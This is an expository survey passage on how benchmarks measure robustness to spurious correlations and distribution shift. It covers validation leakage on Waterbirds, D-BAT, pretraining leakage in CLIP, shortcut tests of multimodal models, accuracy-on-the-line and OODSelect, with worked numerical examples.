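Researchers use validation data to choose a method's settings and to decide when to stop training. In Waterbirds, backgrounds are skewed in the training set but balanced in the validation and test sets. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) expects every method tuned on this validation set to reach a higher worst-group accuracy, because the tuning uses information about the test distribution.

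Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a typical application would use a random part of the training data for validation, and that tuning for worst-group accuracy would then probably be harder and noisier. Their validation set has 1,199 images, including 133 waterbirds on land. A random sample of the training data of that size would include about 14. If a model classifies 75% of such birds correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3.8 points with 133 images and 11.6 points with 14.

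Balanced data and group labels are separate advantages. Suppose that a method has two possible settings, with the following accuracies in per cent:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99 | 95 |
| Landbird on water | 80 | 92 |
| Waterbird on land | 60 | 88 |
| Waterbird on water | 95 | 93 |
| Average with training proportions | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| Average on the actual validation set | 86.8 | 92.8 |

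A researcher who validates on part of the training data without group labels would choose A, whose worst-group accuracy is 60%. With group labels, the same researcher would choose B, which scores 88%. On the actual Waterbirds validation set, the researcher would choose B even without group labels. A paper can therefore truthfully report that it used no group labels on Waterbirds even if it tuned its method to the test distribution.

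This access helps most when a method has a setting that trades accuracy on common groups for accuracy on rare ones. JTT, for example, has a setting for how much extra weight to give the training examples the first network misclassifies. ERM has fewer such settings, but it also gains from a well-chosen stopping time, so a fair comparison requires selecting ERM models with the same validation data.

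Papers often describe a method as needing no group labels when it only does without them in training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) compares several such methods, all of which use a validation set with group labels. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), every method compared uses validation data to choose a model, and DFR also trains its last layer on that data. The method in *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) uses the group-labelled validation images to estimate the groups of the training images, and again to validate the final model. DFR and the *Spread Spurious Attribute* method therefore use the validation set partly as training data.

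*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares methods on CelebA without group labels for the validation set, with most methods selecting models by average accuracy. Performance dropped substantially without these labels, and many methods that infer the groups did worse than ERM. MaskTune was a notable exception. The paper's own method did best, but its competitors' scores come from an earlier publication, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

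A deployer can have group labels only if someone knows about the shortcut. A hospital that has noticed the metal token can check a few hundred X-rays for it in an afternoon, but a score obtained with group labels is of little use to a hospital that hasn't noticed it.

In domain generalization, the corresponding practice is to choose settings by accuracy on the test domain, a method DomainBed treats as an oracle. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this adds. They trained models on three of the contexts in NICO++ and tested them on three others. Compared with validation on the training domains, choosing by test accuracy added 1.26 points for one set of test contexts and 0.49 for the other. When the same settings had to be used for all three test contexts, the gains fell to 0.72 and 0.10. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend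 testing each model on several domains. These gains are small, but many published improvements over ERM are no larger.

They also point out that no selection rule prevents researchers from using test results to narrow the range of settings before they run the official search.

### Unlabelled test data: the case of D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT for training data that several rules fit equally well, as in MNIST-CIFAR. If the first model uses the digit, the second model must give different answers from the first on mismatched images. The second model therefore has to use something else, most likely the vehicle.

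For two classes, the method works as follows:

1. Train a first model $h_1$ with ERM.
2. Train a second model $h_2$ to fit the labelled training data while disagreeing with $h_1$ on unlabelled images $\tilde{x}$. Up to a constant factor, it minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(h_2(x),y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x}} A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2).$$

3. Keep the model with the higher accuracy on labelled validation data.

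The second sum penalizes agreement, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0 for the image $\tilde{x}$, and so on, the penalty is

$$A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2) = -\log\bigl(p_1^{(0)}\,p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}\,p_2^{(0)}\bigr).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels would differ if one were drawn at random from each model's predictions. The penalty is about 3.9 when both models assign 99% probability to the same class, and about 0.02 when they assign it to opposite classes. With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one model predicts and groups all the others together.

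Pagliardini and colleagues ran most experiments twice, once with unlabelled images from the test distribution and once with unlabelled images from elsewhere. MNIST-Fashion is a stacked dataset like MNIST-CIFAR, with coats and dresses instead of vehicles. The Colored MNIST used here gives each digit its own colour. The table shows single-model test accuracy in per cent, with both ERM scores where the two runs had different ones.

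| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, test-like images | D-BAT, other images | Source of the other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3; 27.1 | 90.2 | 90.1 | Digits 5 to 9 in random colours |
| MNIST-Fashion | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 | Digits stacked on other clothes |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 | Digits stacked on frogs, cats and other classes |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4; 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | Art |
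| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 | The validation hospital |

The test-like images for the three artificial datasets had a random digit or colour. Those for Waterbirds came from the balanced validation set, and those for Camelyon17 came from the test hospital. The Office-Home models were trained on product pictures and clip art, and their test-like images came from the real-world photographs on which the models were later tested.

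Without test-like images, D-BAT's gain on MNIST-CIFAR fell from 23 points to 8. On Camelyon17, it fell only from 12.8 points to 8.5. The 8.5-point gain is the more useful result for a hospital, because the unlabelled slides came from a different hospital than the test slides. On Office-Home, single D-BAT models showed no clear gain with or without test-like images.

Even the second version of these experiments used labelled images that resemble the test data. The MNIST-CIFAR training data can't be used to choose between the two trained models, so Pagliardini and colleagues used validation images with random digits, which favour the model that relies on the vehicle. Their validation images for Office-Home were real-world photographs, like the test images. Camelyon17 was the only dataset where the labelled validation data came from a different source than the test data. Comparing D-BAT with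 ERM also doesn't show that D-BAT makes the best use of such images, since DFR could train a new last layer on them.

### When a deployer would have such images

A wildlife agency has unlabelled pictures from a new camera within days, and a hospital has years of scans in its archive. Either could run D-BAT before relying on a model if it can train a network for its own site. A company that sells one finished classifier to hundreds of hospitals can't do this, and a bank can't collect next year's fraudulent messages, so the scores obtained with test-like images are irrelevant to them.

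A deployer with only unlabelled images still has to choose $\alpha$. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation data to find the best values, which were $10^{-4}$ on Waterbirds, $10^{-5}$ on Office-Home and $10^{-6}$ on Camelyon17. If the first model classifies most of the new images correctly, a large $\alpha$ forces the second model to make mistakes.

D-BAT can also fail if the unlabelled images are too easy to tell apart from the training images. If the new hospital's scanner leaves a visible signature, the second model could reverse the first model's answer whenever it detects that signature and copy the answer on every other image. It would then satisfy both parts of the loss without learning anything new about pneumonia. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms.

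### Unlabelled data with the same correlation

D-BAT needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the core feature disagree. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens as such images become rarer. It defines the spurious ratio $r$ as the share of images on which the shortcut gives the correct label. The ratio is 1 if the shortcut is always right, 0.5 if it is useless in a balanced two-class task, and 0 if it is always wrong.

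On MNIST-CIFAR, with a perfect correlation in the training data, D-BAT did best when $r$ was 0 in the unlabelled data, and DivDis, a similar method, did best when it was 0.5. Accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other values of $r$, and both methods approached chance level as $r$ approached 1.

A correct model disagrees with a shortcut model on a share $1-r$ of the images. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the models disagree on every image, which suits $r=0$. DivDis favors statistically independent predictions, and two independent models with balanced predictions disagree on half the images, which suits $r=0.5$. At $r=1$, the correct model agrees with the shortcut model on every image, so D-BAT penalizes the model it should find.

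Real unlabelled data may well look like this. At a new hospital, for example, most X-rays will show both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, or neither. If the presence or absence of a tube matches the diagnosis in 95% of the X-rays, a model that recognizes the collapsed lung itself will disagree with a tube detector on only 5% of them. Without diagnoses, the hospital can't measure how often the tube matches the disease, so it can't tell beforehand which method suits its data. A test on balanced images, such as those in Waterbirds, hides this problem.

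Benoit and colleagues assume that somebody always picks the better of the trained models, which favors both methods. They also found no meaningful improvement from training more than two models. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, moving from the best choice of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, much more than D-BAT gained over ERM on either dataset in the original experiments.

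### Pretrained weights as a source of leakage

To find out how much of a score comes from pretraining on ImageNet, Yu and colleagues trained either only a new last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, or the whole network, which normally works better with enough training data. The table gives average accuracy over the held-out domains.

| Dataset and network | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
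|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, without labels | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| Office-Home, ViT-B/16 | With labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Office-Home, ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3, without labels | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | With labels | 67.3 | 85.3 |

After pretraining on labelled ImageNet images, training the whole network on three Office-Home styles gave slightly worse results than training only the last layer. Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the test accuracy comes from ImageNet rather than from the training domains. Training only the last layer usually compared best on domains that resemble ImageNet. On Office-Home's real-world photographs, it gave 79.7%, against 75.7% for the whole network. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet, it gave 45.9%, against 77.1% for the whole network.

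This is good evidence that pretrained features matter, but it does not fully establish a leak. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues in which training the whole network distorts features that were already good. Training only the last layer could therefore work better even if ImageNet contained nothing like the test images.

A benchmark that compares training methods should measure what each method adds, and pretrained weights can obscure this. This is a problem for the comparison even though people who deploy models also use pretrained networks and have no reason to give them up if they want the highest accuracy. Yu and colleagues recommend using weights pretrained without labels, or no pretraining when the dataset is large enough.

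They reranked ten methods under this rule, with two test domains per model on the larger datasets. RSC, which during training blocks the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh place to second with both sets of weights pretrained without labels, MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3. Fishr fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with MoCo-v3. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, came first every time.

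The changes in rank are partly noise, because with MoCo-v3 the methods in second to seventh place all scored between 71.6% and 72.0%. The new rankings also came from a smaller hyperparameter search, so pretraining isn't the only difference. SWAD's lead is more convincing, because with MoCo-v2 it averaged 69.0%, compared with 65.7% for ERM.

### Removing drawings from web-scale training data

The problem grows with the size of the pretraining data. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches were a new style for models trained on it. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which include sketches, paintings and clip art. Earlier research removed near-duplicates of test images from such a collection and found that CLIP still did well. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that this left at least 11 million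 drawings and other renditions in the training data.

They removed the whole style instead:

1. They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, a public web collection, after removing duplicates.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label covered ambiguous images, such as collages.
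3. They trained classifiers on part of these labels and kept only images that the classifiers assigned with high confidence, aiming for 98% precision. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
4. They used the same classifiers to remove images of the wrong style from the test sets, including ImageNet-R and parts of DomainNet.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million images.

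| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its average accuracy on renditions fell by more than half on the cleaned test sets, but its accuracy on natural images did not fall. On the original test sets, accuracy on renditions fell from 40.7% to 22.0%.

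The second row is a control for ambiguous images, which the natural-only selection also lacks and whose absence might have caused the drop. Replacing 13 million natural images with clear renditions restored the full accuracy, so renditions alone are enough to explain the difference between the natural-only and random selections.

True generalization may be even lower than 17.8%, because the natural-only training data probably still contained some renditions. On held-out labels, about 5% of the images classified as natural were something else.

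The largest of these training sets is much smaller than those used to train commercial models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales, because the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. This is reasonable, though they tested only one type of CLIP network. They also found that natural images help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

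A shop that wants to sort clip art can still use CLIP, because the reason the model works doesn't matter to the shop. But the high score is poor evidence that CLIP would work on kinds of images that are rare on the web, such as microscope slides with an unusual stain.

### Multimodal language models on Waterbirds

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, and people often use them without further training. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models whether each Waterbirds picture showed a waterbird. Their prompt listed the birds that count as waterbirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards. The last column below averages the accuracy lost on waterbirds and on landbirds when the background doesn't match the bird.

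| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 | 34.2 |

All three did worse on mismatched backgrounds, which Hosseini and colleagues see as a clear sign that spurious correlations remain. Yet they doubt that Waterbirds suits such models. The pictures are artificial, so a model may fail because they look strange. Waterbirds was also designed for models that learn from its training set. Multimodal models used without further training do not learn from that set, so any association they make between birds and backgrounds comes from their own training data.

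The second objection is stronger, because knowing the strength of the injected correlation doesn't help if the model never sees the injected data. The first objection is only partly convincing, because all four groups contain pasted birds. But an albatross in a bamboo forest is also an unusual combination, and we can't tell from the four accuracies whether the model relied on the forest or was confused by the combination.

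Worst-group accuracy is also misleading here. The background affects Llama and Qwen about equally, but Llama's worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower because it answers "yes" more often, even for landbirds on land. LLaVA tends to answer "no", which explains part of its 13.2% accuracy on waterbirds on land.

On CelebA, models usually do worst on blond men, but Qwen2-VL recognized 96.6% of them as blond, compared with 41.1% for the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues. Qwen2-VL did worst on women without blond hair, at 74.8%. Hosseini and colleagues found that people also disagree about the hair colour in many of the pictures it appeared to get wrong.

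They propose a test with ordinary photographs instead. For each type of object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, such as a feeder with a bird. An object detector then ranks the photographs by how clearly they show each cue. Finally, the researchers ask the model whether the object is present and compare its answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Qwen3.5 recognized objects in 96.9% of the photographs with the strongest cue and 86.4% of those without it. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 88.0% and 67.6%. Cues also led models to report objects that weren't there. Qwen3.5 did so in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without it.

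These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap for each object, out of up to 32 candidates. They did compare their results with a random baseline and found that chance does not explain them. A harder problem is that photographs without the cue may differ in other ways. A bird far from any feeder may also be smaller in the picture or half hidden by leaves, and the model may miss it for that reason.

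## What the relation between ID and OOD accuracy shows

Researchers can examine a benchmark itself, rather than one method, by testing hundreds of different models on it and checking whether those with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. On most popular benchmarks they do. Some researchers conclude that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, and others that these benchmarks fail to test for them.

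### How to make and read the plot

The standard version of the test comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, although several earlier papers had noticed the same pattern, according to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). It has three steps:

1. Train many models on the same data, varying the type of model, the settings, the random seed and the number of training examples.
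2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and on an OOD test set.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, both on a probit scale.

The probit of an accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, and the points then follow a straight line much more closely:

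$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

The slope $a$ gives the OOD gain that usually comes with an ID gain. If $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy should score about 75.8% on the OOD data, and one with 97.7% should score about 91.9%. The correlation shows how closely the models follow the line. A model's height above the line is its effective robustness.

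Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
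| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

A tight line means only that the models that did better before the shift also did better after it. Accuracy can still drop sharply, as it did on FMoW, where the line is almost perfect but ERM's worst-region accuracy fell by 26 points.

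The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. It was also weak when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images ($R^2 = 0.44$). When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

They explain the line with a simple model. Two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, have inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift changes these to

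$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,$$

where $\Delta$ is a random direction. For any linear classifier whose training did not depend on $\Delta$, the probit accuracies lie close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses, so the $\beta\Delta$ part of the shift hardly affects it.

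A shift that makes a shortcut fail is a different kind of shift because it changes the feature that the models rely on. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear if someone chooses $\Delta$ with knowledge of the tested models. Their theory therefore explains why the line appears under shifts unrelated to what the models learned, but it gives no reason to expect the line when a shortcut fails.

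### Benchmarks where better ID models do worse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report the opposite pattern on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

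These models had similar ID accuracies, which sometimes made the trend hard to see, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with an added penalty that pushed the layers in each set to rely on different features. The accuracies of these layers varied more, which made the decline obvious. The results also included a rising trend, which suggests that OOD accuracy improves with ID accuracy up to a point and then falls.

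To explain why others had missed this, Teney and colleagues replotted their data, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks in one plot. The decline disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. An earlier large study had found the same pattern on Camelyon17 and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any dataset.

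The choice of models can thus hide an inverse relation. Teney and colleagues criticize Spawrious for this reason. Lynch and colleagues found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on Spawrious, but they had tuned every method for ID accuracy, and all of them scored 98% to 99%. With so little variation in ID accuracy, they could hardly have seen a trend in either direction. DomainBed's training-domain validation has a similar effect, because it discards any model with better OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy.

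Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and the arXiv task from Wild-Time. For these results they used standard training methods, without the diversity penalty. They say they can't estimate how often such patterns occur. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is avoidable, since methods that use knowledge about the task had already exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

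### Label noise can also reverse the line

A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy does not prove that the models rely on a shortcut. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to produce such a correlation. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on OOD error that depends on the noise and these features.

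Suppose a large network learns to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays, 5% of which have the wrong diagnosis. It can fit these errors by giving small weights to incidental details, such as the grain of the image. These weights change few other predictions at that hospital, so ID accuracy can keep rising as the network learns more about pneumonia. If a new hospital's scanner produces much coarser grain, the same weights can make correct predictions wrong. The grain was not a shortcut, because it never predicted pneumonia in the training data.

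According to Sanyal and colleagues, spurious features can contribute to this effect because they overshadow the more complex core features. The remedy still depends on the cause, since correcting the diagnoses would reduce the noise but would not remove a misleading metal token.

### When a shift can reveal a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues ask which shifts can reveal reliance on spurious features at all. Let $f_{\text{all}}$ be the best predictor for the ID data, and $f_{\text{core}}$ the best predictor that ignores unstable features. A test set $T$ is well specified for this purpose only if

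$$A_T(f_{\text{all}}) < A_T(f_{\text{core}}),$$

where $A_T$ is accuracy on $T$. Otherwise a model that uses the shortcut does at least as well as one that ignores it, and the test gives no reason to avoid the shortcut. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives two ways to meet this requirement. The spurious correlation can reverse under the shift, or its signal can become weak enough relative to the noise.

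Colored MNIST makes the condition easy to calculate, because shape is right 75% of the time everywhere and colour 85% of the time in the pooled training data. Suppose that a model follows colour in a share $w$ of the images where shape and colour disagree, and follows shape in the rest. If colour is right with probability $q$ in the test data, the model's accuracies are

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.75 + w\,(0.85 - 0.75), \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.75 + w\,(q - 0.75).$$

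Models that differ only in $w$ therefore lie on a line with slope $(q - 0.75)/0.10$ in ordinary accuracies.

| Colour is right in the test | Colour-only model, ID | Colour-only model, test | Shape-only model, test | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85 | 85 | 75 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 85 | 80 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 85 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 50% | 85 | 50 | 75 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 85 | 10 | 75 | −6.5 |

In the second row, colour becomes slightly less reliable, and the colour-only model loses five points but still beats the shape-only model. A paper could truthfully report that a spurious correlation changed and accuracy fell, even though using the shortcut still gives higher accuracy on the test. For the shape-only model to score higher, colour must become less reliable than shape, though its correlation with the label doesn't have to reverse.

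Whether the condition holds depends on the split, including its training domains, so a dataset can satisfy it in one experiment and fail it in another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) includes an example with Colored MNIST. After a domain where colour is right 20% of the time was added, standard methods' worst result across domains came much closer to their typical one. The condition predicts this because, if colour is right 90%, 80% and 20% of the time in three training domains of equal size, it is right only 63% of the time overall, which makes shape the better predictor in training as well.

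The plot can still hide a harmful shortcut if the tested models all rely on it equally. Suppose that every model follows colour half the time when colour and shape disagree, and that colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. If one model's shape predictions are right 60% of the time in both settings and another's are right 80% of the time, their ID accuracies are 72.5% and 82.5%, and their test accuracies are 35% and 45%. The line has a slope of 1, although the shortcut makes each model's accuracy 37.5 points lower on the test than on the training distribution. A line with a positive slope is therefore good evidence against a harmful shortcut only if the models differ in how much they use it.

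### Which benchmarks show the line

In most of the datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited, OOD accuracy rises roughly linearly with ID accuracy, so they recommend using natural interventions, such as a pandemic, as a source of better datasets. A pandemic can quickly change which patients come to a hospital and why. This may break a correlation that had held for years, without anyone having to edit an image.

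The later OODSelect study reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between ID and OOD accuracy on seven test sets from this literature: PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, two hospitals from Camelyon17, the online comments in CivilComments, and a collection of chest X-rays.

The Camelyon17 figures of 0.99 and 0.80 differ from the results of Miller and colleagues, who found no clear line, and Teney and colleagues, who found a falling one, but the hospitals also differ. Those in the OODSelect study have 129,838 and 146,722 patches, while the official WILDS test hospital has 85,054. The models differ too, since the OODSelect study includes many kinds of network and Teney and colleagues varied only the last layer. A claim that Camelyon17 is on the line is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hospital and the models.

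The metric can also change the answer, as Waterbirds illustrates. Suppose that a network has the following accuracies early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95 | 99 |
| Landbird on water | 85 | 88 |
| Waterbird on land | 70 | 60 |
| Waterbird on water | 85 | 97 |
| Average with training proportions | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Average on the balanced test set | 87.2 | 90.2 |
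| Worst group | 70 | 60 |

Sagawa and colleagues reported an average that weights the test groups by their training shares, which estimates ID accuracy. Average accuracy on the balanced test set rises with this estimate, so plotting the two would show accuracy on the line. Plotting worst-group accuracy instead would show the opposite trend. If a paper used the weighted average as its measure of OOD accuracy, it would plot two estimates of ID accuracy against each other, and the line would be meaningless.

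### OODSelect

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues, a different team with the same lead author, search a test set for examples on which the line fails. Their method, OODSelect, needs no group labels:

1. Train many models on the ID data, and record for every OOD example which models classify it correctly.
2. Choose the number $S$ of examples to select.
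3. Give each example a selection weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

If $\mathbf{s}$ is the list of weights, the third step minimizes

$$\text{corr}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl(S - \lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert_1\bigr)^2,$$

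where the second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The team used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to vision transformers. They selected examples with 60% of the models, chose the best version of the selection with another 20%, and reported results for the remaining 20%.

In Terra Incognita, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from the held-out camera and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. The rejected images tend to resemble the training data and include bobcats in daylight in the middle of the picture. The selected ones include half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. For the chest X-rays, the team trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a selected 55,000.

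The table shows the largest subsets on which the correlation is −0.3 or lower, which the team counts as negative. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test set | Pearson, all examples | Selected examples | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
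| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Some of these detailed results are weaker than the headline ones. The correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46, compared with −0.60 in the paper's main figure. For the 1,000 Terra Incognita images, Spearman's correlation is only −0.22. The team says that its conclusions hold with either Pearson's or Spearman's correlation, but the two have opposite signs on PACS and at hospital 5. A few unusual models may therefore produce the negative Pearson correlations there.

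The X-rays and comments provide the best evidence. On 30,000 selected X-rays, 42% of the total, both correlations are −0.99. The conference version of the abstract says that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of aggregation, while another version says it "is often" one. The conference wording is more cautious and fits these mixed results better.

### Does selecting by outcome create the pattern?

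OODSelect picks examples that models with higher ID accuracy tend to get wrong. Critics can object that searching through thousands of examples for a negative correlation will always turn one up. Similarly, in the theory of Miller and colleagues, an adversary who knows the tested models can break the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

The correlation stayed negative on the final 20% of the models, which were not used for selection. This partly answers this objection, because examples that merely reflected chance errors of the selection models would not be expected to produce a negative correlation on new ones. In a stricter test on the X-rays, related networks, such as all ResNets, were kept on the same side of the split. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The search did not always succeed,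 since it found only small subsets in PACS.

These checks show that some test sets contain examples that models with higher ID accuracy get wrong more often, but they don't show that spurious correlations are the reason. If some X-rays have the wrong label, better models will predict that label less often, whether the models are new or old.

The team responds by comparing these results with those for the examples that the most models misclassify. If mislabelled or difficult examples caused the effect, these should show it too, but the team reports correlations near zero. The correlation of 0.00 for the 1,000 hardest X-rays, however, probably arises because almost every model gets almost all of them wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. With 7,500 hard X-rays, where the models do differ, the correlation is −0.44. At hospital 5, the Spearman correlation is −0.74 for the 2,500 hardest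 patches and +0.26 for those that OODSelect chose. Label errors could therefore still explain part of the effect.

Results for vision-language models give some evidence that label errors don't explain the reversal. Among the models the team tested without training them on the ID data, those with higher accuracy on the ID images also did better on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the selected images were mostly mislabelled, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. The reversal seems to depend on training with the ID data, as it would if models learned a shortcut from those data. The team warns that these results don't show that vision-language models are robust, since the models may have seen these public datasets before, and models with little skill at reading X-rays or tissue slides would provide weak evidence.

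The selected X-rays differ medically from the rest. "Pleural Other", a category of conditions of the lining of the lung, appears in 68% of them and in 61% of the full set, though with so many images even a small difference like this can be statistically significant. The share of patients with support devices such as tubes also differs, which fits the worry that models detect a treatment instead of a disease. The share of images without a finding is almost the same (39% and 38%), so the selection did not simply favour one class.

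For photographs, the team used language and vision models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest. One description of the images selected from VLCS, a dataset of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, was "x-ray or radiographic". The team considers this approach unreliable.

### A large subset can contain few affected examples

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science describes the X-ray result in stronger terms. It reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital. This does not mean that the models harm three quarters of the patients.

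Suppose better models do worse on 1,000 images, with accuracy falling from 60% for the weakest model to 50% for the strongest. Now add 9,000 images that every model classifies correctly. Accuracy on all 10,000 falls only from 96% to 95%, but Spearman's correlation does not change, and Pearson's wouldn't either if the axes used ordinary accuracies. OODSelect has to select $S$ examples, so it can include many harmless ones without weakening the correlation.

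The size of a subset is therefore not the number of patients for whom better models do worse, and a hospital can't tell from a correlation of −0.99 whether the best models lose one point of accuracy or thirty. To judge the harm, it would also need the slope, or it could compare the accuracy of the best and the average models on the selected images.

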